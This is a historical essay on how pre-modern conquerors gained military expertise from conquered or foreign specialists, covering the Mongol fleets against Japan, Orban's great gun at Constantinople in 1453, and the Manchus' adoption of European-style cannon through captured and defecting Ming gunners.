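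The hulls only partly fit this picture. According to *Ships on the Seabed*, an article about the search, the first ship was about 27 metres long and the second about 20. Both had V-shaped or rounded bottoms and bulkheads, and the archaeologists assign both to the southern fleet. In 2024 divers reached the keel of the third ship. Kunitake and Voytishek think it was probably built in Zhejiang, on the coast south of the Yangtze. The ship held a short sword in its scabbard and a bundle of arrows, which suggests that it carried soldiers.

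These finds show little so far about how well the ships were built. Kunitake and Voytishek judge the first hull too damaged for anyone to work out exactly how it was built, although *Shipwreck from Mongol invasion fleet discovered off Japan* (2011), an early report, described it as nearly complete, with planks still attached to 12 metres of keel. Divers have uncovered only the upper part of the second hull.

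The age of the wood is the best clue to whether the fleet was newly built. Kunitake and Voytishek report radiocarbon dates for ten samples from the invasion ships, the latest about 1253, and conclude that the builders used timber felled 28 years before the invasion. The gap may be smaller, because wood from the middle of a trunk grew years before the tree was felled. Still, the dates fit a fleet of mostly old ships better than one built hurriedly from fresh timber.

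Delgado considers the ships the most advanced warships of their time, built on generations of Chinese engineering, and thinks Qubilai squandered them in poorly executed attacks. Sasaki instead describes a mix of grain carriers, warships and landing craft, many of which could not have crossed the sea on their own. The loose timbers fit Sasaki's account better, but the larger hulls are consistent with Delgado's, and on either account the fleet contained good ships.

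### Ships, weather, defenders and commanders

Miller blames the failures in Japan and Southeast Asia partly on "hastily built ships and impressed sailors" who did badly outside their home waters. The main evidence is that the southern fleet suffered far more than the eastern one. According to a Korean record, 80% of the eastern force got home.

But this comparison hardly supports the idea that forced labour produced bad ships, because the ships from the yards with the most forced labour did better. Miller describes massive forced labour in Korea and northern China but finds no reports of forced logging south of the Yangtze, where the Yuan presumably bought or requisitioned their timber.

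The comparison is also an unfair test of the ships, because many of the Korean ones may have missed the worst of the storm. Sasaki suggests that the Korean sailors saw it coming and left, or hauled their smaller ships onto a beach. Yoshifumi Ikeda, who led the team that found the first hull, thinks much of the eastern fleet may have gone home from Iki without entering Imari Bay. Korean objects are scarce in the bay, which supports his view.

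Unsuitable ships are a more plausible problem than badly built ones. Shallow-hulled river barges were dangerous in open water, and Qubilai had moved river units to the coast to free the coastal ships for Japan. But large seagoing ships could not get close to the beach, so an invasion fleet needed some shallow boats, and finding river craft at Takashima does not prove that anyone had made a mistake.

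The storm is the best-supported cause of the destruction in 1281. In 1994 workers rebuilding a harbour on Takashima uncovered four wooden anchors in a row, all pointing south. Ikeda thinks the wind dragged them northwards until they broke loose from their ships, which then crashed into one another. The bay is usually sheltered, but typhoons can blow straight up it from the south. Even well-built ships packed together at anchor would have been in serious trouble in such a wind.

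However, the fleet was still at anchor when the storm struck in August because of the Japanese defence. The title of Conlan's 2001 book on the invasions, *In Little Need of Divine Intervention*, sums up this view. After 1274 the Japanese had built stone walls along the beaches where the Mongols might land. In 1281 the walls kept the eastern army from advancing inland, so it had to camp on an island at the entrance to Hakata Bay. Night attacks, sickness and damage to its ships then drove it back to Iki. By then it had spent weeks off Kyushu without gaining a foothold on the mainland, and the weather had not yet done it much harm.

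Divided command helped the defenders. Ikeda thinks that if the two fleets had arrived together, their ships would have filled Hakata Bay and threatened Japan much more seriously. Arahan's illness was bad luck, but the plan was also risky because it depended on fleets from two countries meeting at sea, and the eastern army could not wait long without food.

The Japanese defence probably mattered most, since it kept the fleet at sea until the typhoon season. The late arrival of the southern fleet gave the defenders much of the time they needed. The storm then turned a failing invasion into a disaster. The defeat is not much of an argument against relying on acquired skill, because a navy built entirely by Mongol shipwrights would have faced the same walls and the same typhoon.

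Conquerors who acquired skill by command risked getting unsuitable ships and unwilling crews. Qubilai could order 600 ships and get them, much as the Arab governors of Egypt could order caulkers, but a Yangtze shipwright with a quota to meet had good reason to build the kind of boat he already knew. The conscripts had little reason to risk their lives. Most men in the southern fleet came from a state that Qubilai had destroyed two years earlier, and their commander, Fan Wenhu, was a Song general who had surrendered to him. Their morale may well have been low, though no source shows that they fought badly.

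### Orders for a third invasion

In 1282 Qubilai ordered 4,000 more ships. The Song had used taxes on trade to buy most of their navy's timber on the market. Qubilai's officials in the north instead sent thousands of soldiers into the hills, where they reportedly cut 186,000 logs in one season for a single group of shipyards. Elsewhere soldiers seized private stocks of timber and tore down houses. Revolts broke out across southern China, and Qubilai had to suspend the work.

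Qubilai used some of the ships elsewhere. His general Sögetü sailed to Champa with a fleet said to number 1,000 ships, landed and won several battles, but later died fighting in northern Vietnam. When Qubilai called off the invasion of Japan in 1286, the people of Zhejiang, where the third ship at Takashima was probably built, reportedly cheered as loudly as thunder.

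## Hiring a cannon founder for the siege of Constantinople

The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II hired a Hungarian founder, Orban, to make the largest gun he used against Constantinople in 1453. Qubilai had ordered his ships from people he had already conquered, but the Ottomans had not conquered Hungary, so in that respect Mehmed simply paid for a foreigner's skill. However, Orban had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, and he came to Mehmed from Constantinople while the sultan was preparing to attack it. Whether this counts as an acquired capability depends mostly on what the Ottomans could already do and how much Orban's work changed the siege.

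### The unpaid stipend

The main account is by the Greek historian Doukas, whose *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* appeared in English in 1975. The cannon founder Orban had come to Constantinople some years before the siege and told the emperor's ministers about his trade. The emperor granted him a stipend that Doukas thought unworthy of his skill, but nobody paid it. In 1452, desperate, Orban left for the Ottoman court, where Mehmed gave him food, clothing and good pay. Doukas does not give the amount, but he says a quarter of it would have kept Orban in Constantinople.

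Mehmed asked Orban whether he could cast a gun big enough to break the city's walls. Orban replied that he knew the walls exactly and that his gun would reduce to dust "even the walls of Babylon", but that he could not promise to fire it properly. Mehmed told him to cast the gun and leave the firing to the sultan, so Mehmed must have thought he had, or could find, people who knew how.

Doukas can hardly have known the exact words, and the remark about a quarter of the pay sounds like a moral added afterwards. But he was well placed to hear the story. He was in Ottoman territory that winter, and he later interviewed some of the janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, according to Angold's (2011) review of a study of the siege by Marios Philippides and Walter Hanak.

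### Casting and moving the gun

Kritovoulos, a Greek who governed an island for Mehmed and wrote a history favourable to him, describes how the founders cast the great gun:

1. They kneaded fine clay for many days with chopped linen and hemp, then shaped it into a core 40 spans long. The core had the shape of the space inside the gun, wide in front for the stone and narrow behind for the powder.
2. They fitted a hollow clay mould around the core, leaving a gap of about one span for the bronze. Iron, timber, earth and stones held the mould together against the weight of the metal.
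3. They built two furnaces beside the mould and worked the bellows for three days and nights, until the metal was completely liquid.
4. They let the bronze run into the mould until it covered the core and stood a cubit above it.
5. When it had cooled, they removed the clay and scraped the gun smooth.

A mistake in almost any of these steps could ruin the gun. Damp clay gives off steam, which leaves bubbles in the metal. If the core shifts, one side of the barrel comes out too thin. If the bronze starts to set before the mould is full, it leaves a weak seam.

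People learned to avoid these mistakes by casting other large objects. Peifer points out in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* that European gun founders used the same techniques as bell founders. Muslim towns did not use church bells, so the Ottomans presumably had fewer workshops with this experience. The skill was scarce even in Europe. Ágoston (2013) writes in *War-Winning Weapons?* that most states had only a limited capacity to make bombards large enough to demolish castle walls.

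The gun's size is fairly well established. If a span was about 8 inches, the barrel was 27 feet (8 m) long, with a bore of about 30 inches (76 cm). HistoryNet gives the same bore and 8 inches of bronze around it, but these figures probably come from Kritovoulos. The weight of the shot is a better check. Leonard of Chios, a bishop who lived through the siege, put it at 1,200 pounds (544 kg), according to Edwin Pears's *Destruction of the Greek Empire*. A stone ball of that weight would be about 29 inches across, which fits the bore closely.

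The weight of the gun is less certain. Kritovoulos's measurements imply roughly 30 tonnes of bronze if the front and back parts were equally long, while modern accounts often give 19 tonnes. Either figure is several times the weight of Mons Meg, a bombard in Edinburgh that weighs a little over five tons and fired a 549-pound stone.

According to Doukas, the casting took three months. In January 1453 Mehmed tested the gun outside his palace at Edirne, then the Ottoman capital. He warned the townspeople beforehand so that the noise would not cause miscarriages. The stone flew a mile and made a hole a fathom deep. Sixty oxen then pulled the gun towards Constantinople on thirty linked wagons, with 200 men on each side to keep it from slipping. Another 250 men went ahead to build wooden bridges over rough ground. The journey of about 140 miles took all of February and March.

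Kritovoulos instead says the founders cast the gun after the siege had begun. He may have the order wrong, or he may be describing a second casting, since Pears, following Leonard, reports that the great gun was lost during the siege and then recast.

### What the Ottomans already had

The Ottomans were building up their artillery quickly before Orban arrived. Mehmed's father, Murad II, brought some small cannon to his failed siege of Constantinople in 1422. Angold cites research by E. C. Antoche, who found that the Ottomans had virtually no artillery at the battle of Varna in 1444, yet beat the Hungarians at Kosovo four years later largely thanks to their field guns. Mehmed fought at Kosovo as a teenager.

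In 1452 Mehmed built a fortress on the Bosphorus to control ships sailing to and from the Black Sea. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Final Siege and Fall of Constantinople (1453)* cites the Ottoman historian Tursun Bey, who says the fortress had twenty openings for cannon. Doukas says that some of its guns fired balls of more than 600 pounds, and one of them sank a Venetian ship that refused to stop. Orban arrived while the fortress was going up and may have cast some of these guns, so they don't reliably show what Ottoman founders could do alone.

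Mehmed had other founders besides Orban. Kritovoulos never names Orban and always refers to the cannon-makers as a group. In his account, they tell Mehmed that they need one more gun besides those they already have. The online encyclopedia KÜRE Ansiklopedi lists Ali, Müslihiddin and Saruca among the founders who cast Mehmed's largest guns, and Peifer mentions Germans as well as Hungarians.

Ágoston concludes that firearms seldom decided a campaign without many other advantages. Bombardments often failed, he writes, because heavy guns were hard to haul and founders, gunners, shot and powder were in short supply. Castles usually surrendered because they ran out of food, ammunition or men, or because no relief army was coming. His book *Guns for the Sultan* draws on Ottoman archives. *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History*, a review by Muslim Heritage, reports that most Ottoman siege guns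 were considerably smaller than historians had assumed.

Mehmed had many of those other advantages at Constantinople. Doukas repeats a scouts' report of more than 400,000 Ottoman soldiers, which is far too high, but his estimate of twenty Turks to each defender shows how uneven the numbers seemed. The city also had to guard its harbour, the Golden Horn, which it had closed with a floating barrier. When his fleet could not break through, Mehmed had his men build a timber slipway over the hill behind Galata, the Genoese town across the harbour. They dragged the ships on cradles for about 1.5 km, using cables and capstans. Kritovoulos gives the number of ships as 67, while Doukas gives it as 80.

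This did not depend on Orban's skill, but it exposed more than 5 km of harbour wall that the defenders had left almost unguarded. They had to take men from other sections, where one man was already covering two or three battlements.

### Whether the walls would have fallen without the great gun

Historians disagree about how much the artillery as a whole achieved. Anthony Kaldellis, who has written a new history of the siege, thinks the cannon was decisive. In an interview for Greek Reporter's *Why Constantinople’s Fall Was Not Inevitable* (2026), he points out that no land army had ever overcome the land walls before the Ottomans shot them to rubble over nearly two months. Philippides and Hanak consider the guns relatively ineffective and their effect mostly psychological. Kelly DeVries thinks the large guns may not have done decisive damage to the land walls, but that mortars near the harbour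 overstretched the defence. Kritovoulos describes such a mortar sinking a ship with its second shot and credits Mehmed with the idea, though he had good reason to flatter the sultan.

Kaldellis seems to have the better case on the land walls. Kritovoulos reports that much of the outer wall soon fell, along with two towers of the main wall. The defenders first hung bales of wool over the wall, which hardly helped, and then filled the gaps with stakes, brushwood and earth. This worked much better because the stone cannonballs sank into the earth, as they did in the rammed-earth walls of China. But by about the fiftieth day, Mehmed told his officers that the land wall was broken in three places. Pears, writing in 1903, found three places where it was ruined enough to let an army through, though earthquakes have damaged the walls too.

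For the great gun's own share, the table combines Leonard's weight for its shot with the numbers of other guns given in the online article *Cannon and the Fall of Constantinople*.

| Guns | Number | Weight of each ball | One shot from every gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great gun | 1 | 1,200 lb | 1,200 lb |
| Large bombards | 11 | 500 lb | 5,500 lb |
| Smaller guns | 50 | 200 lb | 10,000 lb |

If every gun fired once, the great gun threw about 7% of the total weight of stone. Its real share was probably lower, because smaller guns were quicker to load. Modern accounts often credit it with seven shots a day, but the same article puts the maximum at three and reports that the barrel began to crack after two days. Weight alone understates the gun's effect, though, because one very heavy ball can crack masonry that would survive several light ones.

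Accounts also differ on how long the gun lasted. In Pears's account, it was destroyed, either by the defenders or in an accident that killed Orban, and its replacement brought down a tower in the Lycus valley, the weakest part of the land walls. Doukas says the gun survived the siege because its maker soaked it with oil after every shot, which kept cold air out of the pores of the metal. The explanation about pores is doubtful, but the oil may well have reduced cracking by slowing the cooling. Angold says Mehmed sent Orban to the harbour during the siege, perhaps to supervise the mortars, which does not fit an early death.

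The other sixty guns would probably still have opened the walls without this one, though perhaps more slowly. But Mehmed had reason to hurry. He had heard that a convoy had reached Chios and feared that help would arrive by sea. The siege was also expensive, and according to İstanbul Tarihi, his chief minister, Halil Pasha, had opposed it from the start.

The last assault, on the night of 28–29 May, was also close. The defenders threw back two waves. The janissaries broke through after the Genoese commander, Giovanni Giustiniani, was wounded and left the wall. Kaldellis calls the result "very, very close". A slightly smaller breach might therefore have saved the city, but the city might also have held if Giustiniani had not been wounded.

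Losing Orban altogether would have hurt Mehmed more, because Orban probably cast several of the other large guns too, though how many is unknown. By 1452 the Ottomans already had other founders and better guns than in 1422. Constantinople would quite likely have held against guns like those of 1422, but Orban was responsible for only part of the improvement since then.

Even good guns did not guarantee success. Stephen Turnbull's *The Art of Renaissance Warfare* stresses that the same army, with the same commander and weapons, failed when Mehmed attacked Belgrade in 1456. A Hungarian army under John Hunyadi had come to relieve Belgrade, while Constantinople had received no help on that scale.

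### Whether the emperor could have kept Orban

Constantine XI was very short of money. Early in his reign, Mehmed had cut off the emperor's income from villages along the river Strymon. *Venice, Genoa, and John VIII Palaeologus' Renovation of the Fortifications of Constantinople* (Philippides, 2016) describes how Constantine tried to tax the Venetians' wine sales, in breach of a treaty, and failed. Much of the city's wealth had passed to Italian residents. Later chroniclers accuse the few rich Greeks of swearing they were poor when Constantine begged them for loans. They may have told these stories partly to find someone to blame.

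Still, Constantine could probably have afforded one craftsman. He paid Giustiniani's soldiers, promised their commander the island of Lemnos, and sent officials to buy grain. Orban's stipend seems to have been more a low priority than an impossible expense. The failure of the 1422 siege had given people confidence in the walls, according to The Arts Fuse's *Not with a Crash but a Siege*. A founder was also of limited use to a ruler who could not buy much bronze. The main reason to pay Orban was to keep him from Mehmed, and the ministers may not have thought of that.

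Constantine could not have outbid the sultan, but Orban apparently stayed in the city for years on little or nothing, so a small wage paid on time might well have kept him there. The emperor could also have refused to let him leave, as he did with Venetian merchant galleys he wanted for the defence, though a founder held against his will might not have worked well.

If Constantine had kept Orban, Mehmed would have lacked Orban's knowledge of the walls and probably his largest gun, but he could still have obtained siege artillery. European founders sold their skill to whoever could pay, and Constantine could not have hired them all. He could not even stop his Genoese neighbours in Galata, some of whom fought on the walls by day, from selling the Ottomans oil for the cannon.

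The Ottomans did not need Orban for long. In 1464 a founder named Munir Ali cast Mehmed a bronze gun that weighs about 17 tonnes and survives in England. Whether Munir Ali learned from Orban's work or from the other founders is unknown. Ágoston (2014), in *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, writes that the Ottomans went on to improve the weapons they had acquired and to make their own guns and munitions.

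## Winning over gunners and their cannon in the Manchu conquest

The Manchus won over whole units from the Ming dynasty, whereas Mehmed II had gained one man's skill from Orban. In 1633 two mutinous Ming commanders, Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming, joined the Manchus with about 4,000 soldiers and sailors, including officers in charge of European-style cannon and gunpowder. The Manchus had already been casting such cannon for two years, using captured founders.

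### Defeat at Ningyuan

The Manchus did not need cannon to win battles in the open. *The Defeat in the Battle of Saerhu (1619)* (Huang, 2008) describes how their archers and armoured cavalry completely defeated a Ming army that had plenty of firearms. The Ming responded by building walled cities along the narrow corridor that led from Manchu territory to the Great Wall. In 1626 the Manchu ruler Nurhaci attacked one of these cities, Ningyuan, and the Ming beat off a major Manchu assault for the first time in eight years.

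Many people at the time credited a new type of gun, which the Ming called the "red-barbarian cannon" after the Dutch and the English. The founders who cast it worked out every dimension from the width of the bore. The bore was usually at least twenty times as long as it was wide, and the metal was thickest at the closed end, where the powder exploded.

The position of the guns may have mattered as much as how they were made. Chung (2025), in *Ethnicizing Artillery Technology*, cites the historian Nicola Di Cosmo, who points out that the Ming had previously put their cannon in front of their cities, where Manchu cavalry could charge the crews. At Ningyuan they moved the guns onto the walls.

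Some of the early guns came from the wreck of a European trading ship, the *Unicorn*. Catholic officials such as Xu Guangqi also pressed the Ming to adopt European methods. According to *The Introduction of European Fortification in the Late Ming Period*, the government bought cannon from Macao several times and hired Portuguese gunners to train its artillery crews. One group of instructors went to Beijing in 1627. That year Nurhaci's son and successor, Hong Taiji, attacked Ningyuan again, then Jinzhou further north, but took neither.

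### Captured founders and the first gun

In 1629 Hong Taiji rode through Mongolia to avoid the forts and raided northern China as far as Beijing. His army brought back gunsmiths, several of them from the city of Yongping. Many became bondservants, unfree workers who belonged to Manchu households. Ding Qiming, another captive, assembled a crew who knew how to make the new cannon, and they cast the first one for the Manchus on 8 February 1631.

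Tong Yangxing supervised the work. He was a merchant from a Chinese-speaking frontier family, and he had spied for Nurhaci, escaped from a Ming prison and married into the Manchu ruling family. The gun no longer exists, but Huang Yi-Long estimates that it weighed 1.8 to 3 tonnes and had a bore of 10.7 to 13.5 cm. An iron ball to fit that bore would weigh roughly 5 to 10 kg.

The Manchus had people who could make heavy cannon before they had many who could use them. In April 1631 Hong Taiji inspected a new Chinese corps under Tong. The records list only 24 gunners and two powder makers among its roughly 3,600 soldiers and officers. Most of the others moved guns and carts or fought as ordinary infantry and cavalry.

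That September the corps went to Dalinghe, a newly rebuilt Ming city with nearly 14,000 defenders. Hong Taiji had learned from Ningyuan and did not try to storm Dalinghe. His men dug a ditch and built a wall around the city, while Tong's gunners attacked the small forts outside. At the first fort, cannonballs smashed the battlements and killed one man, and the other defenders surrendered. The nearly 600 people in a larger fort surrendered after three days of fire from six of the new cannon and 54 older Chinese ones. The Manchus found about a month's food inside.

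The city surrendered on 21 November, after 82 days, by which time people inside were eating human flesh. According to the official Qing chronicle, the artillery programme was the main reason for this success. Chung credits the blockade instead, because the guns were never used against the city wall. But the guns did help Hong Taiji complete the blockade quickly, and the captured food probably fed his army for much of the rest of the siege.

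### The mutineers from Shandong

Kong and Geng had commanded troops in the Ming artillery corps at Dengzhou, a port in Shandong, and had learned gunnery from the Portuguese. They rebelled, took Dengzhou in early 1632 and captured more than twenty red-barbarian cannon. About a dozen Portuguese advisers died in the mutiny. When Ming forces drove the rebels out in 1633, they escaped by sea and offered to join Hong Taiji.

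Kong claimed to have tens of thousands of armoured men and more than a hundred ships. The lists he sent a few weeks later showed 3,643 soldiers and 448 sailors, for a total of 12,151 people including their families. He may also have brought only a few of the guns, since one of Hong Taiji's advisers expected six or seven.

The lists also name officers for firearms, for the red-barbarian cannon and for gunpowder. The captured gunsmiths had enabled the Manchus to make a cannon, but Kong and Geng brought a working organisation of men who had trained and fought together, which was probably more valuable than the guns. They also knew how to fight at sea, and within about a year they helped take Lüshun, a Ming port across the strait from Shandong.

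However, they did not know how to take a large city with cannon. During the mutiny they had besieged Laizhou for more than six months. Their guns did terrible damage and killed the city's commander, but they never sent infantry in straight after a bombardment, so the defenders always had time to repair the wall.

### Chinese officers in the banner system

Every Manchu household belonged to one of eight banners, which were both army divisions and the units through which the state raised taxes and labour. Hong Taiji controlled some banners, and powerful nobles controlled the rest. At first Tong's corps was a temporary force of men borrowed from the banners. After Dalinghe, the captured Ming gunners were also divided among the banners.

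Tong wanted the guns and gunners in one place, so in 1632 he asked Hong Taiji for more Chinese soldiers and every large cannon in the country, adding that "a hundred heavy cannons are not too many". Another officer, Ma Guangyuan, proposed dividing 200 gunners from Yongping and Dalinghe among the corps's six regiments, to drill together in peacetime and fight together in war. He also wanted labourers to work the gunners' land, since full-time instructors had no time to farm.

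Hong Taiji accepted much of this. In August 1633, soon after Kong and Geng arrived, he conscripted 1,580 Chinese men from Manchu households. That autumn the gunners practised firing blanks at charging infantry and cavalry. By mid-1634 the corps had more than thirty European-style cannon and a new name, the Heavy Army.

It became one Chinese banner, then two in 1637, four in 1639 and eight in 1642, with Chinese officers in command throughout. Hong Taiji rejected an adviser's proposal to put a Manchu supervisor over them. Chung suggests that Hong Taiji did not want any Manchu noble to control such a useful force. Kong and Geng kept their own separate armies, much as the Mongols had left some units from northern China under their existing leaders.

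Chung argues that Chinese officers shaped these reforms by bargaining with the ruler, who needed their guns. The memorials support this, since many of the changes the officers proposed in them soon followed. But officers did not need gunnery experience to gain high rank. Of the 27 officers appointed to the four banners in 1639, only seven had recorded experience with artillery. The Manchus mostly chose men who had been with them for years and trained them in gunnery afterwards. By 1643 at least 41 of the 64 officers in the eight Chinese banners had used artillery in a siege.

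### Learning to break a wall

Heavy guns were hard to move. When Hong Taiji, who had by now named his state the Qing, invaded Korea in the winter of 1636–37, his main force reached the Korean capital in 28 days, but the heavy guns took 39. The guns then battered the fortress of Namhan, where the king had taken refuge. The defenders patched the broken walls effectively with grain baskets that they filled with earth, soaked with water and left to freeze. The king came out only after the Qing had captured his family on an island and he had little hope of relief.

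In March 1639 Hong Taiji tried to take the Ming city of Songshan by bombardment and assault. The Chinese banners, the corps that Tong had started, now operated 27 of his thirty heavy cannon. Kong, Geng and a third defector, Shang Kexi, had one each. Their armies were also important to the siege because they supplied all 1,081 of the soldiers who received rewards for carrying powder.

By three in the afternoon the guns had destroyed the battlements on the south wall. One of the princes thought it was too late for an assault. Kong objected, perhaps remembering Laizhou, but Hong Taiji waited until the next morning to attack, and the defenders threw his men back. The army then ran short of ammunition, an attempt to dig mines also failed, and Hong Taiji gave up after five weeks.

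He accused the Chinese commanders of supplying bad cannonballs and lying about the ammunition because they did not want to hurt other Chinese. Some of the balls had in fact shattered as they left the barrel. Chung's explanation, that the army had never tried a siege like this and misjudged the timing and the supplies, seems more likely. Because the Manchus relied on people who had changed sides, ordinary incompetence could look like treason. Hong Taiji pardoned the two senior commanders but split their force into four banners, which reduced the power of each.

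The table follows Chung's account of the main sieges.

| Siege | Length | What the guns did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalinghe, 1631 | 82 days | took outlying forts | starved into surrender |
| Namhan, Korea, 1637 | about 6 weeks | broke battlements | king surrendered after the capture of his family |
| Songshan, 1639 | 5 weeks | broke battlements | Qing withdrew |
| Jinzhou, 1641–42 | about a year | took outlying forts | surrendered without hope of relief |
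| Songshan, 1641–42 | about 6 months | took outlying forts | an officer inside helped the Qing |
| Tashan, May 1642 | 2 days of bombardment | brought down about 60 m of wall | stormed |
| Xingshan, May 1642 | 2 days | brought down about 80 m of wall | surrendered |

Between the two attacks on Songshan, Hong Taiji went back to blockade. From 1640 his troops farmed land near Jinzhou and destroyed the Ming harvest. The Ming sent a relief army of reportedly 130,000 men, though other estimates are lower. In September 1641 Hong Taiji placed his camp across its supply route and captured its stores. One Ming general fled before the agreed hour, the others followed in disorder, and the Qing ambushed them. Only about 40,000 escaped, a quarter of them to Songshan, where the Qing soon besieged them.

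Tashan and Xingshan were the first walled cities that the Qing took mainly with cannon. After Tashan fell, Hong Taiji wrote that gunners should aim at the middle of the wall, not the battlements, and that the infantry should wait until the wall was in ruins. At Tashan the guns fired through the night and opened the breach by noon, which left the afternoon for the assault. Qing soldiers killed all 7,000 defenders, which helps explain why Xingshan surrendered as soon as its own wall gave way.

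Hong Taiji boasted to his vassals that his men had entered Tashan without ladders. An officer named Liu Zhongjin was the first to climb up, according to a biography translated in CUHK Library's *The Importance of Firearms through Battles in the Late-Ming Period*. Both accounts could be true if Liu climbed over the rubble.

That year the Qing set up a foundry at Jinzhou and put two of the old gunsmiths in charge, one of them a captive from Yongping. Four large guns cast in 1643 survive. Their bores of 13.5 to 14.5 cm are slightly wider than the estimate for the 1631 gun, so by then the founders could make guns at least as large as their first, and probably more reliably.

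### Guns, blockade and cavalry

Di Cosmo and Huang Yi-Long both think that European artillery transformed warfare in China, but it did not necessarily win the war for the Manchus. Di Cosmo credits the victory at Dalinghe mostly to strategy. By refusing to attack a city full of cannon, Hong Taiji forced the Ming to send relief armies into the open, where his cavalry was stronger. Chung explains the victories at Songshan and Jinzhou in the same way.

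The historian Zhang Jian argues that Hong Taiji's need for infantry and artillery led him to bring Chinese, Koreans and Mongols into the banners, and that their inclusion weakened the Manchu nobles and turned a confederation into a state. Chung accepts part of this but points out that the Mongols got their own eight banners in 1635 as cavalry, without any need for cannon.

The evidence from the sieges favours the historians who stress blockade and cavalry. Songshan and Jinzhou would probably have fallen without heavy cannon, though the Ming could have used the outlying forts to disrupt the blockade for longer. The guns clearly made a difference at Tashan and Xingshan, but no Ming army nearby could still rescue either city, so the Qing could probably have starved them out without cannon, perhaps in a few months. Thirty cannon had not been enough to take Songshan in 1639, when the city still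 expected help.

The years after 1642 are harder to judge. *The Introduction of European-Style Artillery and the Reform of Siege Tactics*, a study of the siege of Jiangyin in 1645, notes that historians know much less about how these guns performed in battle than about their general importance.

### How the Ming lost their lead

The Ming paid for the guns and the instructors, and within about five years the Manchus had the guns and people the instructors had trained. This happened partly because the Ming needed their best gunners and cannon founders near the front, where the enemy could capture them. The mutiny of the Dengzhou corps did more damage, because so much of the new training was at Dengzhou. The Ming lost the corps's officers, cannon and Portuguese advisers together, and the survivors took what they knew to the Manchus.

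Replacing the instructors was difficult. Officials never fully trusted foreign soldiers, and one contingent of gunners and musketeers from Macao got no further north than Nanchang, in southern China.

The Ming also had to spread their heavy guns along a chain of cities, while Hong Taiji could concentrate thirty against a single wall. At Tashan and Xingshan the Qing captured more than 800 cannon, but only three were red-barbarian guns. Most of the others were small pieces with a shorter range than the besiegers' guns, so the Qing could set up their own guns close to the walls.

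The Ming had never had the advantage in the field that cannon gave them on city walls. The Jesuit Martino Martini, in a 1654 book transcribed in the blog post *Martino Martini* (2015), blamed "the little skill the Chineses had in the use of Musquets". The Manchus charged so quickly that the musketeers fled before they could reload.

In July 1642, about two months after Xingshan fell, the court asked another Jesuit, Johann Adam Schall von Bell, to set up a cannon foundry, which produced twenty large guns. But the Ming were also fighting rebellions across much of China, and in 1644 a Chinese rebel army under Li Zicheng took Beijing before the Manchus got there. Martini describes a huge garrison and a great quantity of artillery in the city. According to the blog, the city may have been short of cannonballs, since some accounts describe the gunners firing their cannon empty.

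## Why captured and defecting specialists served

Hong Taiji got artillery from captive gunsmiths from Yongping and from Kong Youde and his gunners, who had offered to join him. The two groups had different reasons for serving. A specialist's reasons mattered to a conqueror because they affected how well the specialist worked and whether he stayed.

The table lists six motives and the behaviour we would expect from each. These are mostly inferences, since few specialists left an account of their reasons. Many must have had several motives at once.

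| Motive | Expected behaviour | Main risk to the conqueror |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | obeys while someone is watching | slow work, and flight when the guards look away |
| Family held hostage or moved along | stays, even far from home, and avoids open sabotage | revolt, if taking the hostages causes enough anger |
| Pay and rank | works hard and wants others to notice | exaggerated promises, and departure when the pay stops |
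| Grievance against the old ruler | fights him willingly, even for little pay | loss of interest once he has fallen |
| Belief that the old ruler is doomed | comes over early, often with troops | another change of sides if the war turns |
| A craft that only rulers buy | serves whoever holds the city | little loyalty, but little reason to flee or sabotage either |

### Fear and the sparing of craftsmen

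Fear was strongest just after a city fell. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* reprints Juvaini's account of Bukhara, where the Mongols killed every male taller than the butt of a whip among the Qanqli, the Turkic defenders. Juvaini puts the dead at more than 30,000. The townspeople spared and drafted for siege work had every reason to obey. An overseer could easily see whether they were filling a moat, but he would have had more trouble telling whether a frightened bowmaker was working carefully or stalling.

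The Mongols treated craftsmen better than labourers. Asia for Educators' *The Mongols' Mark on Global History* explains that the Mongols had no artisan class because nomads could not carry a workshop's supplies. At Samarkand, Chinggis Khan ordered his soldiers not to harm craftsmen. At Urgench, south of the Aral Sea, the Mongols drove the inhabitants out, separated the artisans and took them away, according to Weapons and Warfare. They enslaved the children and young women.

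Anyone in such a crowd had good reason to claim a craft. Sun Wei, a northern Chinese armourer in Mongol service, helped people do so. According to his biography in the *Yuan shi*, when he feared a massacre on campaign, he saved many lives by saying he had to search for craftsmen. Some of those he picked out presumably had no useful skill, like the embroiderers who arrived at an Egyptian shipyard as caulkers. Any count of artisans taken from a fallen city may therefore include people who only pretended to have a craft.

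Craftsmen's value to the conquerors could even help save a whole city. When Kaifeng surrendered in 1233, Sübe'etei wanted to kill its people because they had resisted. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser to Chinggis Khan's successor Ögödei, objected that the finest craftsmen and richest families had all gathered there, and that killing them would leave the Mongols with nothing. Ögödei agreed to spare everyone except the Jin ruling clan.

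### Registers, workshops and pay

The Mongols kept track of the craftsmen they spared by counting and registering households. Under the Yuan dynasty, artisan households formed a separate hereditary group, in which sons were supposed to take up their fathers' work. According to Asia for Educators, craftsmen throughout the empire received tax benefits and were exempt from unpaid labour for the state. Registration made runaways easier to trace, and a craftsman's family could lose these benefits if he fled.

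Allsen, drawing on Rashid al-Din, writes that in the early days of the empire some bowyers, arrow-makers and swordsmiths belonged to particular cities, while others worked together in workshops that the Mongol courts supervised directly. All of them received their pay, "at least in principle", through drafts on the provinces.

A draft was an order for a province to pay the holder out of its revenue. Its value depended on the province's finances and the honesty of its officials. A swordsmith whose draft went unpaid was in much the same position as Orban in Constantinople, but could not simply leave. He could work slowly, or make things on the side for private customers. Plano Carpini, the papal envoy, wrote that craftsmen in conquered Muslim cities got a little bread and a small portion of meat three times a week. He was a hostile observer, but his account suggests the benefits did not reach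 everyone.

Drafted craftsmen could still do excellent work. In 1252 German envoys in Hungary admired the troops of Danilo, the ruler of Galicia, whose riders and horses both wore "Tartar armor". Allsen thinks the armour it was copied from almost certainly came from craftsmen in the Islamic East whom the Mongols had drafted. But princes probably chose to copy some of the best armour, so it is weak evidence about the craftsmen's ordinary work.

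For some of these men, working for the new ruler may not have felt like much of a change. Baghdad had a quarter for makers of chainmail, helmets and swords. A swordsmith could sell to private buyers, but large orders for armour came mainly from whoever kept an army. Builders of large trebuchets had even fewer possible customers. This motive is hard to document because chroniclers had little reason to mention a craftsman who carried on working under a new master.

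### Families and grievances

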